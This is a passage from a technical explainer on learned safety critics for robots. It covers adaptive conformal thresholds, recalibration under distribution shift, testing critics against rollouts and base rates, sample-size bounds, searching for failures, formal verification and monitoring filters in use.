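Here l is the current distance to the nearest hazard and ε is the safety value the next state should have. With q at 0.15, γ at 0.98, ε at 0.1 and l at 0.8, the threshold is about 0.26. An action rated 0.2 would pass a fixed threshold of 0.1, but it is below 0.26, so ACoFi switches to the safe policy. If α falls close to zero, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over regardless of the rating.

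In the first test, a simulated car steered around two obstacles to reach a goal. Huriot and colleagues trained the critic with constant speed and exact steering, then disturbed either or both by up to 100% at every step. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps.

| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Safe-policy steps, fixed threshold | Safe-policy steps, ACoFi |
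|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached every goal in every run. ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, but it also intervened more. As long as the car is at least ε from an obstacle, ACoFi's threshold can't be lower than the fixed one, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same gain.

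The second test is better evidence that the timing of the interventions matters. In it, a simulated car drives to goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the fixed threshold averaged 140 unsafe steps per run and used the safe policy for 435 steps. With a target error rate of 0.2, ACoFi averaged 36 unsafe steps and used the safe policy for 424. Both filters cut the number of goals the car reached from 5.9 per run to about 1.2.

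In these results, a step counts as unsafe when the learned value function rates the state as unsafe. Huriot and colleagues don't report how often the cars hit obstacles. The guarantee also covers only learned values, because it limits how often the next learned value falls below the predicted bound. The count of unsafe steps can therefore miss a hazard that the critic hasn't learned to detect.

Suppose the parcel robot's critic rates the loose panel as ordinary floor and predicts a margin of 0.6 metres both before and after the robot steps onto it. The score is zero, so α rises and the filter becomes less cautious with every lucky crossing. Huriot and colleagues assume that the critic's observed errors change along with actual safety, which is reasonable for disturbed steering but not for an unknown hazard.

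### A good average and one bad episode

Even if the critic has learned every hazard, its errors can be rare overall but dangerously clustered. Suppose the parcel robot uses ACoFi with a target error rate of 0.1 and λ of 0.05, and an engineer has capped α at 1. For 99 runs of 500 steps each, the critic never overestimates safety. The first 180 steps raise α from 0.1 to 1, where the margin is zero.

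In run 100, the floor near the ledge is wet, and the critic is too optimistic 11 times in a row. These errors lower α only to about 0.5, so the margin is the median of the past scores, which is still zero. At 2 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the robot travels 2.2 metres during these errors and goes over the ledge. The error rate over all the runs is about 0.02%, far below the target of 10%.

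Without the cap, α would keep rising through the safe runs because scores of zero never count as errors. It would then take even more errors to bring α down. The cap doesn't weaken the upper bound on the average.

Huang and colleagues prove a stronger bound for a rule that adjusts the margin directly. It covers every stretch of W steps, not just the whole history. If the largest possible score is B and each adjustment is scaled by B/10, the number of errors in any stretch is at most:

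target × W + 11

For a target of 0.1 and 500 steps, the limit is 61 errors. This rules out an error at every step but still allows about 12 in a row, enough for the fall in the example. Larger adjustments reduce the constant, but they also make the margin jump after every error.

### When the new threshold changes the behaviour

Adjusting the threshold can also cause distribution shift. A new threshold changes what the robot does, so its failures differ from the ones the engineer used to choose that threshold. A critic's ratings shape its own training data in a similar way.

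Feldman and colleagues tested a quadcopter that hit pillars in 52% of simulated flights. From 25 crashes, they computed a region of suspicious states with a target miss rate of 10%. When they made the flight planner avoid this region, the crash rate fell only to 32%, because the quadcopter now crashed at the corners of the obstacles, outside the region. A recovery policy guided by a learned safety critic lowered the crash rate only to 50%. The researchers suspect that the policy chose unfamiliar actions that the critic wrongly rated as safe.

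The best version did not intervene until the planner's plan entered the region, which set off the alarm. It then steered the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight. The alarm stays calibrated because the quadcopter behaves as it did during calibration until the alarm goes off. This version crashed in 14% of 50 flights.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, take the shift into account before each update. In their main example, a car plans a path that stays outside a radius r around a pedestrian's predicted path. If the car shrinks r, it drives closer, and the pedestrian reacts. Let q be the radius that recent runs under the old plan would have required. The new radius has to satisfy:

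new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|

The constant κ is how much the plan changes when r changes, multiplied by how far the pedestrian's path moves when the plan changes. If the old radius is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.25, the smallest valid radius is 1.2 metres. A larger κ makes the updates more cautious, because the radius moves only a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the way towards q. That fraction is 80% here and would be about 9% if κ were 10.

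With 95% confidence over the calibration data, every update then keeps the chance of a safe run at 90% or more. The guarantee requires a safe starting radius, a feasible plan and a valid κ. The simple update formula works only if κ is below 1, and the proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third. The method also needs a lot of data, at least 150 fresh runs per update for this guarantee. Even with 1,000 runs, it must calibrate for a miss rate of about 6% instead of 10%.

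In the pedestrian simulation, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it at least as often as the target required. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the κ term, the pedestrian almost always left the radius in the early updates. In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and its radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. Every method they compared was completely safe in this simulation, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions. The test used κ = 0.6, which is outside the range where the theory guarantees that the radius will settle.

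*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams, where a change in one robot's margin affects the others. Because robots on the same mission influence each other, each mission counts as one calibration case for each type of robot, however many robots take part. If no new margin satisfies the inequality, the team returns to its initial margin, which must therefore be safe. For a single type of robot with κ of 1 or more, this happens whenever the required margin rises above the current one, because a larger margin adds at least as much possible error as it covers.

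In a simulation of six drones sharing a load, the target was for 90% of missions to stay within the margin. After five updates of 500 missions each, the figures were 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 newtons to 0.16, but the 2,500 missions barely reduced the heavy drones' margin, which fell only to 1.48. The κ term adds caution, and leaving it out of a formation-flying test pushed the results below the target and led to more collisions after the first update.

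### Choosing a repair, recalibrating and stopping

The choice depends on what has changed:

1. If the same kinds of failure occur in new proportions, weight the calibration cases.
2. If the conditions vary within a range that the engineer can measure, enlarge the margin, provided that d is well below α.
3. If the engineer's own updates cause the change, recalibrate after each one and add the κ term.
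4. If the change is unpredictable, use an adaptive margin, but only if errors show up while the robot can still stop and a short series of them does no serious harm.

Letting an adaptive margin tighten a calibrated threshold is safer than letting it loosen one. Adaptation doesn't always improve safety. In one group of cruise-control tests in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a robust filter kept more episodes safe than the adaptive filter did, though the adaptive filter had a shorter average run time.

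To detect unannounced changes, Feldman and colleagues suggest monitoring conformal p-values. The p-value of a new failure is roughly the share of recorded failures that are at least as unusual. If conditions haven't changed, small p-values are rare. The program can start a score at 1 and multiply it by 1/(2√p) after each new failure. Without a shift, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three failures with p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02 raise it from 1 to about 31, which is a good reason to recalibrate. The failures can come from a simulator that matches the new conditions, or from runs that a supervisor stopped in time.

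The engineer should stop the robot after even one failure of a kind missing from the calibration data, because neither weighting nor a larger margin can account for it. The engineer should also stop the robot if the fallback starts to fail or the corrected threshold blocks nearly every action. Restarting then requires a new threshold, calibrated on failures recorded under the new conditions.

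## Testing a critic before relying on it

Before a robot restarts with a new threshold, an engineer should test the critic on runs that played no part in training it or setting the threshold. The early steps below are the cheapest, and they are also the best at locating a fault:

1. Compare the critic's ratings with what happens under the current policy.
2. Count misses and false alarms separately, by type of hazard and near the boundary.
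3. Repeat both steps under planned shifts in the states, the policy and the dynamics.
4. Run the whole agent with the filter on, and count violations, interventions and completed tasks together.
5. Search deliberately for misses that ordinary runs are too few to reveal.

### Comparing ratings with rollouts

In a simulator, the engineer picks a state and an action, takes that action and lets the current policy continue. The filter stays off unless the critic's ratings are meant to describe the filtered policy. A run scores γᵏ if a violation follows k steps later, and 0 otherwise. The critic's prediction should match the average score over many runs.

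Suppose γ is 0.95 and 100 runs start from the same approach to a corner. Thirty of them end in a fall, each ten steps later. The average score is 0.3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a critic's rating of 0.05 is a clear underestimate.

A reachability critic estimates safety under its own fallback policy, so to test the critic, the engineer has to run that fallback instead of the task policy, as Tabbara and colleagues did.

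The engineer should also start some runs in states that the policy rarely visits, and report the critic's error separately for the steps before failures. A single average hides errors on rare hazards. For example, the parcel robot's critic that missed every fall still had the smaller average error.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The usual definition, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* follows, counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any step of the run, even too late to help. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, sets a deadline for useful intervention and counts any later detection as an error. If a critic raises an alarm in 45 of 50 falls, but 12 of those alarms come after the last chance to brake, its detection rate is 90% by the first definition and 66% by the second. *PREFAIL* classifies late alarms as false positives,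 but for a safety filter they are misses, because the robot still falls.

The overall detection rate can also hide poor detection of one type of hazard. A critic that catches 39 of 40 falls on straight paths but only 3 of 10 while turning still scores 84%. A test set made up of open floor and unavoidable falls is too easy, so the engineer should count errors in the boundary region separately.

Scores that summarise performance across all thresholds can also hide differences in error rates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compared two failure monitors that read a robot policy's internal signals. Their ranking scores, which measure how often a failing case scores higher than a successful one, were 0.991 and 0.988, but the first monitor raised half as many false alarms as the second. A filter works at one threshold,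 so the error rates at that threshold matter more than the ranking score.

### The missing base rate

On the shifted USB task, Shithil and Liu's critic caught 57% of the unsafe runs and cleared 91% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Suppose a critic with these rates monitors 10,000 runs, of which 5% would fail:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 285 | 215 | 500 |
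| Run would be safe | 855 | 8,645 | 9,500 |

The critic misses 43% of the failures, and only 285 of its 1,140 alarms, or one in four, are real. Among the runs without an alarm, 2.4% still fail, which is about half the original risk.

A critic that catches 57% of failures and clears 91% of safe runs has a balanced accuracy of 0.74, whatever share of runs fail. But 86% of its alarms would be real if half the runs failed, and only 3% if one run in 200 failed. Balanced accuracy also stays the same if the two rates are swapped. A critic that catches 91% of failures and clears 57% of safe runs would miss far fewer failures, but in 10,000 runs with 500 failures it would raise 4,540 alarms, about 90% of them false.

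Accuracy is an even worse guide. The critic in the table classifies 89% of the runs correctly, but a critic that never raises an alarm would classify 95% correctly.

### Planned shifts

Changing one thing at a time helps identify the cause of an error. For the parcel robot, the engineer could first move the starting positions and obstacles, then swap in a bolder policy, then reduce the braking force. After each change, the engineer has to check the critic against new rollouts, because the true risk may have changed too.

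A test should allow the severity of the shift to be adjusted. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this by sampling obstacle positions at test time with probability proportional to exp(α × d), where d is the distance from the centre of the map. With α at 0.5, a spot 4 units out is about 7 times as likely as the centre, and with α at 1 it is about 55 times as likely. Raising α in steps shows how severe the shift must be before the critic begins to fail.

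Kwon's diabetes experiments are an example of a shift in dynamics because they involve unfamiliar patients. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that uses a learned model to forecast blood glucose and discourages actions with dangerous forecasts. With the CPO algorithm, the shield raised the time that type 2 patients with insulin pumps spent in the healthy range by 13.5 percentage points, to 95%. With another algorithm, it raised time in range for type 2 patients without pumps by 4.5 points but also made their glucose levels more variable. The shield barely helped the weakest policy, probably because it can only choose among actions that are already likely under the policy.

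A shift can also change which filter is safest. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested filters on a simulated humanoid robot. The filters used measured distances and had no learned critic. With 5 obstacles, four of the five filters in the crowding test had no collisions. With 15, a filter based on a control barrier function spent 35 steps in collision and a sliding-mode filter spent 168. With 30, the control barrier filter spent 106 and the sliding-mode filter 96. A potential-field filter went from 0 steps in collision with 5 obstacles to 646 with 30, yet it had the fewest collisions when the distance readings arrived late. The study had few runs, so the small differences may be chance.

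### Running the whole agent

Good ratings don't guarantee a safe robot, because the fallback may fail. Suppose the parcel robot makes 1,000 runs with each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Violations | Runs with an intervention | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Moderate filter | 5 | 120 | 930 |
| Strict filter | 1 | 900 | 80 |

The strict filter has the fewest violations because the robot hardly does anything with it, like the agent in CarButton2 that had no violations and never finished its task. Per parcel delivered, the strict filter has more than twice as many violations as the moderate filter.

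A fair comparison also needs a stricter version of the old critic as a baseline. If the new critic reduces violations but intervenes more often, the engineer should lower the old critic's threshold until both intervene equally often. Any remaining difference in violations then comes from better timing, provided both use the same fallback.

The engineer should also vary the threshold. When Shithil and Liu varied their risk and uncertainty limits by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 9% on every task. They don't report the change in unsafe events, which matters more for judging a threshold.

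### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails.

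The same formula applies to misses, but then n counts only failures. A critic has to catch 29 failures out of 29 to support a miss rate below 10%. If one unfiltered run in 1,000 fails, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 runs.

Comparing two systems can be just as demanding. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Sequential tests, which stop once there is enough evidence, can require fewer trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials along with the percentage, since 15 successes in 18 trials are much weaker evidence than 150 in 180.

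These calculations assume independent runs. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from the state left by earlier jobs, so the whole run has to count as one observation. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of attempts. If the parcel robot's 300 clean runs took place in only ten layouts, the upper bound on the share of new layouts that would cause a failure is 26%, not 1%, assuming the new layouts resemble those ten.

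### Searching for misses

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how easily random testing misses a danger. After training for about 300,000 episodes, a simulated humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall would have required more test episodes than the humanoid had trained for.

They therefore trained a second network to predict failure from the starting position. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of it. The search program repeatedly drew a batch of starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. It typically found a fall within 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search was 198 times faster.

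To find a critic's misses, the program should record violations where all the critic's ratings stayed below the threshold while the robot could still stop. It shouldn't use those ratings to decide where to look, because they are low wherever the critic misses a danger.

The program deliberately chose bad starting positions, so one fall in 33 search episodes is not a failure rate. To estimate the rate, the engineer has to draw starting positions at random from a known distribution that favours dangerous ones, then weight each failure by how common its starting position is in normal use.

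Suppose one run in 1,000 starts beside the loose panel, and half of the runs that start there end in a fall. The test program starts half of its 1,000 runs there and records 250 falls, a raw rate of 25%. Each of these falls has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.05%. A single fall elsewhere would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 0.25%. The estimate is therefore unreliable if the program undersamples a common type of failure.

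Weighting saves many runs when the predictor is good. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extends the idea to disturbances during a run, and its estimates were more accurate than those of standard methods on four systems.

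The search can also miss failures. Uesato's predictor works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures, so some runs should still start at random. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning where to sample also requires many examples of failure. The cases must also be possible in reality, since no braking system can stop for a pedestrian who appears out of nowhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the balance between severity and plausibility the central challenge of such searches.

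Retraining a critic on its misses and then testing it on the same misses shows only that it has memorised them. The engineer should run a new search for misses instead.

### Proving a critic safe

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every state in a given range. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, did this for reachability critics. In their convention, a critic approves an action when Q(s,a) ≤ 0, and they check two conditions:

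1. **Constraint satisfaction:** if the critic approves any action in a state, that state is not itself a violation.
2. **Forward invariance:** after any approved action, the next state offers at least one action that the critic also approves.

Together, these conditions mean that a robot that starts with an approved action can keep taking approved actions forever without a violation. An optimisation program searches the whole range of states and actions for a counterexample. If it finds one, the researchers retrain the critic on it and check again. The critic passes only when the program proves that no counterexample exists.

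A critic that rejects everything also passes, because it approves no actions that would need checking. This happened in practice. The table shows the size of the approved set after retraining and in the final verified critic.

| System | New network, retrained | New network, verified | Ordinary network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Point mass on a plane | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0 |
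| Steered vehicle | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Robot arm | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 |

One branch of the new network processes the state, another processes the state and action together, and the network multiplies their outputs. The approved set remained useful on all four systems, though verification shrank it by 10% to 33%. Before retraining, the critics had approved some hazardous states even in these simple tasks.

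The systems are tiny by robotics standards. State and action together consist of three to six numbers, whereas a critic that reads camera images has thousands of inputs. The network has 2,560 adjustable parameters, and each branch has two hidden layers of 32 units.

The proof also assumes that a known equation exactly determines the next state, with no randomness. Li, Hu and colleagues call their filter model-free because it doesn't need the equation while the robot runs, but verifying the critic does require it. If the real floor gives the parcel robot less grip than the equation specifies, the robot can still fall during an approach that a verified critic rated safe.

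Related methods can handle larger networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies another type of safety function by replacing the network and the dynamics with simple upper and lower bounds, region by region. On two tests, this took 2 and 6 seconds, compared with 11 and 30 minutes for an established solver. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under three minutes. The hardest test took 36 minutes and three million regions, which had to be smallest near the safety boundary. The method still requires known dynamics, or at least reliable bounds on them.

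A controller may be safe even when the proof of its safety fails, because the bounds used in the proof may be too loose. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) adds that blocking the last action before a violation may not repair a controller, since the decisive mistake can come many steps earlier. The paper's method works backwards from the violation to find that mistake and changes the controller only there.

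In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) settle for a statistical guarantee, which they apply to a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. When bounding one quantity, the formula they use requires about 1,600 samples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. Their method takes extra samples near the edge of the certified region to recover safe states that the first pass excluded. The guarantee holds only for states drawn in the same way as the samples, so distribution shift remains a problem.

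### From symptom to cause

The same violation can have several causes. The table gives a first check for each common pattern.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with low ratings, all at one kind of place | Hazard missing from the data | Count recorded failures of that type, then collect more in a simulator |
| Ratings match rollouts under an old policy but not the current one | Stale predictions | Freeze the policy, train the critic further and see whether its ratings drift |
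| The filter blocks nearly everything | Uniform pessimism | Compare ratings for braking and accelerating in the same state |
| All critics in an ensemble agree on a low rating before a violation | Shared data, inputs or training targets | Look for the hazard in the data, and check whether the sensors can detect it |
| Ratings still separate safe from unsafe runs, but misses exceed the target | Threshold no longer valid | Recalibrate on failures from the new conditions |
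| Few misses among random accepted actions, many among the policy's | Policy seeks out the critic's errors | Add the policy's own accepted actions to the test and training data |
| Alarms come in time, but the robot still fails | Weak fallback | Start the fallback from states where alarms occurred |
| Ratings are right in the simulator and wrong on the robot | Different dynamics | Measure braking or grip on the real robot, away from hazards |

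### Signs to watch in use

An engineer can monitor the critic before it controls anything by running it in *shadow mode*. The critic rates every action on the working robot, but the existing safety system makes the decisions. The engineer can then see how often the critic would have intervened.

Once the filter is active, the log should contain the proposed action, the executed action, the rating, the uncertainty and the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in network and drone control, disagreement between proposed and executed actions is often a better sign of failure than reward. If the log holds only executed actions, a policy that has started proposing unsafe actions can look safe for as long as the filter catches them.

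A sudden rise in interventions is a useful warning. If the parcel robot normally has two interventions per 100 runs, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one of every 900 sets of 100 runs. The cause may be a new policy, a new environment or a failing sensor.

A fall in interventions is harder to interpret. In one of Shithil and Liu's training sessions on the real robot, the intervention rate declined as the policy improved. But the rate can also fall because the robot has moved somewhere the critic can't recognise the hazards. To tell which has happened, the engineer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the critic, such as the robot's smallest distance from the ledge in each run. If interventions fall while the robot passes closer to the ledge, the critic is probably missing hazards.

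Huriot and colleagues adjust their filter using the gap between a state's predicted safety and the updated value one step later. An engineer can plot this gap as another early warning sign. A growing gap suggests that the dynamics have changed, but a small gap is only weak evidence of safety because the critic may not detect the hazard.

The log should also record what operators do. If they raise the threshold, switch the filter off or steer around places where the filter stops the robot, false alarms have become a safety problem. If a violation occurs without a timely alarm, the robot should stop operating until the engineer has found the cause, even if the overall violation rate is still within its limit.
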